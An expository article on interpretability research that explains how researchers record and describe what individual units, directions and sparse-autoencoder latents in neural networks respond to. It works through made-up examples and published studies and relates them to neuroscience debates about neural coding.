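# What the firing patterns of learned units reveal about a network's computation

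## Units, their activations and the claims made from them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Nobody writes the rules such a program follows. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, without showing what each number does. One of the oldest ways to interpret a network is to pick a single quantity inside it, observe which inputs make it rise, and name it after those inputs. A quantity that rises for pictures of cats becomes "the cat unit", and people then tend to say that the network uses it to recognise cats. That may well be true, but observing that the quantity rises for pictures of cats does not establish it.

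### A layer of three neurons

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the list before it, and each number belongs to one neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example layer of three neurons. The previous layer holds the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the learned weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The sums for the other two neurons are 1.57 and −3.02. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative sum with zero, so the layer's final values are 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

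A *unit* is any single quantity inside a network that a researcher can record. Its value on a given input is its *activation*, and it *fires* when that value is well above zero. A neuron is a unit, and so is a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a network's *features*, the properties of the input that its units respond to, correspond to directions, and often to single neurons, which are a special case of directions.

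To see why anyone would want a weighted combination, suppose that three neurons respond to four kinds of picture like this (the numbers are made up):

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Cat direction | Cat latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Printed text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 fire on cats, and each also fires on two other kinds of picture. The cat direction adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts that of neuron 3. It separates cats from cars and text, but a human face still raises its value halfway to the level for cats. The cat *latent* subtracts 1 from the direction's value and sets any negative result to zero, which leaves it at zero for the human face.

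A latent also has a direction that it writes. When the cat latent fires at 1, it contributes the pattern (1, 1, 0), which is exactly what the three neurons held. Latents for cars and text work the same way with the signs swapped, and one for human faces adds all three neurons and subtracts 2. Four latents can thus reproduce the activations of three neurons without loss when each picture contains one thing, but the method depends on few features being present at once. If a picture shows a cat in front of a car, the activations add up to (2, 1, 1). The cat and car latents fire correctly, but the human-face latent also fires, even though the picture contains no human.

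A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns latents of this sort from recorded activations, so that nobody has to pick the features beforehand. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write a layer's activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ, with *f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i*, *d*ᵢ is the direction it writes, *W*ₑ holds the weights from the neurons to the latents, and the *b* terms are constant offsets, like the "subtract 1" above. Training pushes the sum towards the original activations and penalizes the latents' total activation, so that most latents stay at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues did this for the 512 neurons of a very small language model, using 8 billion recorded samples, and focused mostly on one set of 4,096 latents.

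### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Real networks contain units like those in the made-up layer. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects some subtle property shared by all three, because images synthesised to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. In the language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

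The usual explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Ideally each neuron would fire for only one feature, such as the colour red, but there may be far more features worth representing than there are neurons. If each feature is rare, their directions can overlap with little harm beyond occasionally making an absent feature seem present, like the human face above. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which two neurons represent three colours, with red at (1, 0) and green and blue a third of a turn to either side. A latent's threshold is useful when features overlap in this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features stored in a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half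 of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out, because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Feature directions that are at right angles to one another, and so not in superposition, can still run diagonally across the neurons, which means each neuron picks up several features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a case in which the training objective favours a polysemantic neuron. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts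 the right word for A but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

A neuron that responds to several things is hard to label, so many researchers turned to directions and latents instead. But latents need the same scrutiny as neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a reconstruction from 16 million latents replaced the original activations inside GPT-4. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The latents an SAE finds also depend on the data used to train it. Researchers may also have given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues,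 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

### Where the practice comes from

Naming cells after what excites them is a habit from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described the receptive fields of single neurons in the cat's visual cortex: the patch of the visual field, and the arrangement of light and dark within it, that makes a given cell fire. Later studies reported much pickier cells. Feucht and Bau retell the best-known case, from 2005, in which a neuron in a human hippocampus fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. (One of the scientists behind that study has since come to doubt this line of work.)

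Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) brought the method to deep networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They reasoned that the input that activates a unit most could be "a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. One way to find that input is to search existing images, but then one has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. Another is to synthesise it by starting from random pixels, then repeatedly calculating how the activation would change with each pixel and shifting the image accordingly, while holding its overall magnitude fixed. They tried nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images, and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

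The cat unit dates from 2011, when Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct still frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*). They looked for the neuron that best separated 10,000 cat faces from 18,409 other images, trying 20 thresholds on each neuron and keeping the best one. The best neuron classified 74.8% of the images correctly. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network before training scored 66.0%.

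### Five things that "this is a cat unit" can mean

Someone who calls that neuron a cat unit might be making any of these claims:

1. Firing: the unit fires on cats.
2. Information: its activation depends on whether a cat is in the picture.
3. Usable form: that information is in a form that the network could use.
4. Use: the network does use it.
5. Function: detecting cats is what the unit is for.

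A unit that fires on cats carries no information about them if it fires on everything else too. This is why Le and colleagues needed the 18,409 other images, and why the unit's accuracy should be compared with 64.8%, the score for labelling every image "no cat". The unit scored ten points higher, so it does carry information about cats, though it still gets a quarter of the images wrong. Precision and recall separate its false alarms from its misses. A unit that goes quiet whenever a cat appears is also informative, even though it never fires on one.

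Suppose a unit's activation is near 0.5 for cats, near 0 for landscapes and near 1 for cars. Anyone with the recordings can pick out the cats, but a single later neuron that reads only this unit cannot. It can only multiply the activation by a weight and compare the result with a threshold, so if it responds to cats, it also responds to cars or landscapes. Two later neurons together could pick out the cats. Whether a form is usable therefore depends on the *reader*, meaning whatever takes the activation as input and uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as the classic example from biology. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before a weighted sum could extract it.

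The original cat unit is an example of information in a usable form that nothing uses. Le and colleagues found it in the highest layer of their network, so no later layer took its activation as input. They later added classifiers on top of that layer to sort photographs into thousands of categories, and retrained the whole network. The classifiers could then have used the cat signal, but whether they did is unknown, because Le and colleagues measured the unit's activation and never altered it.

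The gap between use and function is harder to see. A classifier might have a unit that responds to a fur texture found mostly on cats in its training photographs. Later layers use the unit to identify cats, and the classifier does worse on cats without it. Still, "fur detector" seems to describe the unit's function better than "cat detector". Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". Biologists have the same trouble with the frog's optic tectum, which responds to small dark moving spots and triggers snapping at prey. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the signal means food or merely a small moving object. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it only if the signal means food.

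### Representation as information, as usable and as used

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, came to similar distinctions by asking what their fields mean by "representation". They list four aspects: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful (relevant to the system's goals), it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. Usefulness is not a separate item among the five claims above. For example, a rat's brain may hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form, but this information doesn't help the rat look for food along the corridors, though it could help if the rat wanted to climb out.

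The four aspects combine into three levels at which researchers work. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information about something. This definition is so permissive that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image also represents, at the same time, the boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture. Level 2 requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both, and researchers typically test this by checking whether a simple decoder can extract it. Such a test supports an account of how the system could work. Level 3 requires the state to have a causal role in what the system does, and so concerns how the system actually works.

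Baker and colleagues insist, with good reason, that the levels are not a ranking. An engineer building a new classifier on top of an existing network needs only Level 2, because how the old network uses the information doesn't matter to the new classifier. Someone who wants to know why the network called a particular photograph a cat needs Level 3. But Level 3 excludes some things that a researcher studying learning would want to include, such as a foreign phrase that someone memorises by sound and understands only years later. Le and colleagues wanted to show that a network can learn a selective detector without labels, and their recordings were enough for that. Problems arise when researchers publish evidence for one level as a claim about another. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their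 publications, and none placed it at a lower one.

### The order in which researchers test the claims

Researchers record a unit's activity first, partly because recording takes little effort and partly because every later test needs a hypothesis about what the unit responds to. Recordings give direct evidence about when the unit fires and what information its activity carries. To test whether that information is in a usable form, the researcher must choose what will read it, either their own decoder or a later layer of the network. Recordings alone can't support claims beyond that point. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from mere presence to an explanation of the computation. They put a successful decoder near the bottom and, near the top, require an intervention on the feature and a measurement of what changes in behaviour. So the researcher removes or strengthens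 the unit, observes how the output changes, and traces which later parts of the network pass the effect on.

Olah and colleagues follow much of this route in arguing that InceptionV1 has curve detectors. They synthesised images that excite the units, collected photographs that also excite them, and tested them with artificial curves at different rotations. They then read the weights leading into the units and checked that the later units drawing on them detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. The order is a matter of convenience, and some researchers reverse it. Arora and colleagues begin with neurons that affect the output and then ask what those neurons encode. In either order, researchers judge a unit's function last, because that judgement has to fit both the inputs that excite the unit and the effects it has.

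## Recording and describing what a unit responds to

To describe a unit, a researcher records its activation on a chosen set of inputs, looks at inputs from the whole range of activations, writes a description, and tests that description on new inputs. Many people do less. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the inputs on which the unit fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. A description can pass that check even if the unit fires mostly on other things.

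### Choosing inputs and recording activations

A recording can only show how a unit responds to the inputs the researcher included. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text for examples of SAE latents firing. They needed at least 15 examples per latent, so they excluded any latent that fired less than about once in 130,000 tokens. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran about 1.3 million photographs through the image classifier AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, so their results don't cover how its units respond to photographs it misclassifies.

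The researcher also has to decide what counts as one activation. Many image classifiers compute the same unit at many positions in the picture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average over the positions to get one number per picture, so a unit that fires strongly on a small cat in the corner gets a low value. A language model computes an activation for every token, but the cause of that activation may lie well before the token. When Tian and colleagues cut their examples down to ten tokens on either side of the one where the latent fired, many latents stopped firing on their own examples.

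### A unit whose best examples all look right

Suppose that a feature occurs in 1 token in 1,000, and that a unit fires on 90% of the tokens that have it and on 1% of the tokens that don't. In a million tokens, 1,000 have the feature, and the unit fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 9,990 of the other 999,000. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 8% (900 out of 10,890), because tokens without the feature are 999 times as common as tokens with it.

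Now suppose the unit fires more strongly on tokens with the feature than on any others. Its 100 strongest examples then all have the feature, and so do the next 800. A researcher who reads only those will name the unit after the feature, although about eleven of every twelve firings are on something else. The researcher can catch this mistake by dividing the activations into bands, from barely above zero to the maximum, and reading a random sample from each. It also helps to look at inputs that have the feature but leave the unit at zero, since no list of firings will contain them.

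Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly show monarch butterflies. Earlier researchers had counted a unit as an "object detector" if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared a label, which would make this one a monarch detector. But the data contain 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 include only about 5% of them, and the unit's activation is exactly zero for 72 of them.

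Lowering the threshold includes more monarch images but adds far more images of other things. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximizes the sum of recall and the share of non-monarch images below the threshold. More than 99% of the images above that threshold show something other than a monarch. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in pictures of monarchs than in other pictures.

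They concede that how selective a unit must be to be called a "detector" is a question of terminology. One reasonable minimum they suggest is that, at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The monarch unit fails this test at both thresholds described here, with too many misses at the high one and too many false alarms at the low one.

### The class selectivity index

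Researchers often summarise a recording in a single number, the class selectivity index. They average the unit's activation over each class of input and pick out the class with the highest average. If *μ*ₚ is the average for that preferred class and *μ*ᵣ is the average for the rest, then

selectivity index = (*μ*ₚ − *μ*ᵣ) / (*μ*ₚ + *μ*ᵣ)

Leavitt and Morcos compute the class selectivity index from activations after the ReLU, which are never negative, and add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never fires. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

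If the made-up unit above has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, its index is (0.90 − 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.01), or 0.98, even though its precision is 8%. The index compares average responses and does not account for how common each class is, so a high index is easy to get when every class is rare. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in one late layer of AlexNet. The index was above 0.9 for 1,487 of them, but a single class made up more than 90% of the top 60 images for only 14.

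A unit's preferred class can also fail to match the images that excite it most. Gale and colleagues synthesised images that strongly excite another AlexNet unit, and the people who looked at them saw dogs. The photograph that excited the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

The index can also mislead in the other direction because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score. For example, if a unit's activation is 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five, its index is only (1 − 4/9) / (1 + 4/9), or about 0.38, although its activation rules out half the classes. The index does not show whether a network relies on its more selective units, and testing that requires ablation.

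### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Information theory offers measures that don't depend on a preferred class. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define three relations between a feature *s*, a neural response *r* and other features *n*. These definitions also apply directly to a unit's activation.

They rest on two quantities. The entropy *H*(*x*) = −Σᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ) log *p*(*x*ᵢ) measures how uncertain the value of *x* is. The mutual information *I*(*s*;*r*) = *H*(*s*) − *H*(*s*|*r*) measures how much of the uncertainty about *s* disappears once *r* is known, where *H*(*s*|*r*) is the uncertainty that remains. Then:

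- Sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*). This is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*). This is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains.
- Invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*) / *H*(*r*|*s*). It equals 1 if, among inputs with the same value of *s*, the other features explain none of the variation in the response.

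For the made-up unit, counted as either firing or not, the feature's entropy is 0.0114 bits, the unit's is 0.0866 bits, and their mutual information is 0.0055 bits. That gives a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.06. These terms have different definitions in medical testing, where sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. By those definitions, the unit's values would be 0.90 and 0.99. Pohl and colleagues warn against confusing the two pairs of definitions. Under theirs, the low specificity indicates, as the low precision did, that most of the unit's firing has to do with something other than the feature.

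Invariance matters because features tend to occur together. Pohl and colleagues use the example of ripe apples. Suppose (the numbers are again made up) that an experiment has 50 red apples, of which 45 are ripe, and 50 green ones, of which 5 are ripe. A unit that fires on every red apple and no green one has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53, so a researcher who recorded only ripeness might call it a ripeness unit. A researcher who also recorded colour could see that the unit responds the same way to ripe and unripe apples of the same colour. With colour held fixed, its firing carries no information about ripeness, so its invariance to colour is 0.

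Conditional sensitivity, *I*(*s*;*r*|*n*) / *H*(*s*|*n*), quantifies this comparison, but only for features the experimenter included. The first experiment would have shown no sign of a problem. A better experiment would use a variety of apple that can be green when ripe, so that the two features vary independently. The same precaution applies to photographs, where cats usually have fur.

These ratios are harder to estimate than to define because activations are continuous. Researchers often sort activations into bins before estimating entropies, but Pohl and colleagues note that binning introduces biases. They also describe a fourth relation, functionality, which concerns what later processing does with the response.

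### Scoring a description

A description is a claim about which inputs make the unit fire and which don't, though some researchers instead describe a unit by its effects on the output. Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to show why scoring a description requires checking both kinds of input. The unit fires on the pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right description is "pet".

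"Animal" also fits every picture that makes the unit fire, so its precision is a perfect 1, the same as for "pet". Recall catches that mistake, because the unit fires on only half of the animals, but it misses a different one. The unit fires on every dog, so the recall for "dog" is also 1. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will fire.)

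*Intersection over union* solves the problem. It is the number of pictures that both fit the description and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

They turned this idea into two tests for any scoring method. The first test deletes a random half of the correct labels, and the second adds labels that don't belong. The score should fall in both cases, because the labels describe too little in the first and too much in the second. Five of 18 methods passed both tests: intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

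The made-up unit with 8% precision shows how far the methods can disagree:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000 | 0.99 | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | average of 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.945 | No |
| Recall | 900 / 1,000 | 0.90 | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.90 − 0.01 | 0.89 | No |
| Pearson correlation | between the feature and firing | 0.27 | Yes |
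| F1 score | 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 10,890) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 900 / 10,990 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Precision | 900 / 10,890 | 0.08 | No |

The ROC curve plots the share of tokens with the feature on which the unit fires against the share of tokens without it on which the unit fires, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing. Like accuracy, the area looks excellent here because the unit correctly stays silent on nearly all of the 999,000 tokens without the feature. A unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.999.

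Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, and a method that passes them still needs a sensible cut-off. Network Dissection, a well-known procedure for labelling units in image classifiers, uses intersection over union on the pixels of each picture, but counts a unit as a detector at any score above 0.04. Gale and colleagues took the top-scoring "bus" unit from each of three networks and found that none reached 75% precision on the 60 images that activated it most strongly.

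### Letting a language model write the description

A large model has too many units for people to read examples for each one, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the method gives a language model a sequence of tokens and the neuron's activation on each, and the model writes a short description of the neuron. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

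OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, responds to, and released the descriptions. It reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Testing counterexamples is also good practice for people who describe a neuron from examples.

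Even the best descriptions turned out to be unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own assessment rated as well explained. Where the description predicted that the neuron would fire, the prediction was right 64% of the time. (They call this precision. With the description taken as the name of a feature, as above, it is recall.)

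A bad description can earn a good score partly because of how the test examples are chosen. To save computation, Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mixture of the neuron's strongest examples and random ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of sampling fails their tests. For example, the made-up unit's firing has a correlation of 0.27 with the feature over all tokens. In a sample of half its strongest examples and half random tokens, the correlation is about 0.99, because the sample leaves out nearly all of the false firings.

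Later work made the process cheap enough for SAEs. *Open source automated interpretability* (Juang, Paulo and colleagues, 2024) marked the tokens that activate a latent most instead of listing every token with its activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the prediction of activations with two simpler tasks. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to predict which of several texts activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Fuzzing scores correlate with those from the older, more expensive method.

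### New text that resembles the examples

All these scores depend on a written description. If a latent called "harmful requests" doesn't activate on half of all harmful requests, the description may be too broad or the latent may be failing to detect inputs it should, and the score doesn't show which. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by not using a description.

For each latent, they collected 15 texts on which it fires, the ten that activate it most strongly and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it to write ten similar texts, and measured the share of new texts that made the latent fire. They call this share the latent's sensitivity, but it is much closer to recall than to the ratio that Pohl and colleagues define. For example, a latent that fires on a sentence about expensive watermelons should also fire on a new one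 about a watermelon-eating contest. In early trials, they also included an automatically generated description in the request, and the new texts made the latent fire less often. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, annotators who didn't know where each text came from compared it with real examples. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to make the latent fire to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the latent did fire. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated.

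The main test used an SAE with about a million latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most latents did well. But 1,347 latents looked easy to interpret because their automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9 for fit, and 82 of these (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts that resembled their own examples. Of those 82, 23 fired on no more than a fifth. One known cause is *feature absorption*. A latent for mathematics can fail to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra latent fires instead, and training rewards the SAE for using fewer latents at once.

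Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. These averages probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing on shortened examples, which together made up 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The test also doesn't measure precision, so a latent that fired on every new text about watermelons could score well even if it also fired on a lot of text about other things.

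### The same neuron on another dataset

A description can also fit new inputs from one collection of text but fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) report an example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they looked for the sentences that most raised one of these numbers, neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

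Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a randomly chosen direction, so the 80% figure is not good evidence that the neurons are meaningful. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

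They explain this by treating each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Sentences on similar subjects lie near one another, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. The ten sentences of a dataset that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be close together and to share a subject, which depends on the region the dataset occupies. Even a direction that the network never uses is likely to have top examples that share a subject.

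Some directions in BERT may still have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often particular words appear as a neuron's activation rises. Within any one dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For the novels and the Wikipedia passages together, the share was about 7%. So some patterns carry over, but most of those found in one dataset would mislead a researcher about the other.

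They recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets. Their study also suggests running random directions through the same procedure, since doing so showed that a clear pattern was weak evidence. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the source of the text is one of the other features *n*, and a researcher who uses a single dataset can't measure a unit's invariance to it.

### A random network as a control

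Random directions in a trained network still reflect what the network learned, so a stricter control is to make the network itself random. Le and colleagues did a version of this when they compared their cat unit with the best neuron before training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs and automatic descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

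They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they made versions whose parameters were replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. One version kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens, and another randomised them too. They also included the models as they were before any training. They trained SAEs on all of these, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters write and score the descriptions.

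In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that they were not simply meaningless in the other conditions.

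That contrast suggests that the high scores come from latents that respond to a single word. Even in a network with random weights, a word that always enters in the same form leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can pick up the trace, and a language model can easily describe a latent that fires on one word. One latent from a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in the names of Starkville, Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the Marvel character Tony Stark, although the model had learned nothing about any of them.

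The random control shows that a high average score is not evidence that a model learned the features in question or computes anything interesting with them. Any paper that reports such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's concepts therefore needs to show that they are higher than those for a randomised version of the same model.

A latent's description can be accurate whether or not training produced the latent. One that fires on "Stark" can be used to find that word in a text either way. Heap and colleagues also say explicitly that their result doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models. They measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across different tokens. In the random models, most latents fired on one or a few tokens, and the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description scored. The trained models also contained latents that fired on many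 different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, a difference that the average score hid. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features.

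## Deciding whether the reader is the researcher or the network

A researcher who uses the "Stark" latent to find that word in a text knows which text went in, can compare thousands of recordings and can train whatever decoder the job needs. A neuron in the next layer receives one set of activations at a time and applies weights already fixed by training. The researcher can therefore learn a lot from activity that has no effect on what the network does. Neuroscientists argued about this before interpretability researchers did, because they also name signals after what an outside observer can learn from them.

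### The experimenter and the cortex as receivers

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) argues that neuroscientists tend to forget the receiver. Most studies measure what an experimenter can learn from brain activity ("experimenter-as-receiver"), although the question is usually what the rest of the brain can do with that activity ("cortex-as-receiver").

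They illustrate this with a thermostat, in which a wire runs from a temperature gauge to a heater. In the usual design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each burst of current switches the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. In a third, only the timing of the pulses matters. An engineer who measures the current precisely but never looks at the heater can't tell which design this is, and so can't tell what a given current does.

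A researcher may be able to tell that an edge is present from the firing of one cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), like those Hubel and Wiesel found, even if the rest of the brain doesn't use the cell that way. The next area might respond only to a pattern across many cells, or to the exact timing of their spikes, in which case one cell's firing rate has no message of its own. Maps in the visual cortex are an even clearer case. Neighbouring neurons there respond to neighbouring points on the retina, so an experimenter can work out where an object is from where the activity is. Yet it is hard to see how a neuron elsewhere could be influenced by the fact that two of its inputs lie side by side. Likewise, shuffling the neurons of a fully connected layer in an artificial network, along with their weights, leaves every output the same, so any pattern in the order of the neurons is visible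 only to the researcher.

de-Wit and colleagues reserve the word "information" for signals that a receiver in the brain uses, and call everything else "potential information". Mutual information needs no receiver, so a unit can carry a full bit about the input in the statistical sense and nothing at all in theirs.

They accept experimenters as receivers when that is the purpose, as when doctors scan an unresponsive patient for signs of consciousness. An engineer who builds a new classifier on top of an existing network is in the same position. For claims about the brain itself, they recommend experiments that identify a receiver. Their best example is a study that recorded V1 and a later visual area, V4, at the same time. Signals going forward to V4 had higher frequencies than signals coming back. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 raised activity in V4, and inducing low-frequency activity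 in V4 raised activity in V1. The study therefore identified the sender, the receiver and the aspect of the signal that mattered.

### Whether a brain decodes anything

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the idea of a neural code is at fault, partly because what a neuron's firing conveys depends on details of the experiment that the firing doesn't carry. Suppose a neuron fires more when a line approaches a certain angle and also when the line gets brighter. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can work out the angle from the firing rate, but the brain has to deal with lines of every brightness and can't work out the angle from that neuron alone.

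In *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), Brette replies to his critics by asking "information for whom?" and objects even to the more careful account by de-Wit and colleagues. A decoder turns a signal back into the original message. Experimenters do this when they convert firing rates into angles, but a brain never converts its activity back into properties of the stimulus. If one part of the brain did read a code as an experimenter does, explaining how that part understands what it has read would require another reader.

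This is a good objection to the idea that later layers "decode" a cat signal, if decoding means recovering the concept of a cat. But reading doesn't require translation. A neuron that multiplies an activation by a weight and passes on the result is a reader in the sense that matters here, and it doesn't need a second reader inside it. One of Brette's examples shows why the effect is the important part. The firing rate of heart cells rises with running speed, yet few people would call that rate a code for speed. They would say that the firing makes the heart beat.

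### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They focus mainly on brain scans. A scanner measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, while a person looks at, say, stripes tilted one way or the other. The researcher trains a linear classifier to identify the tilt from some of the scans and tests it on the rest.

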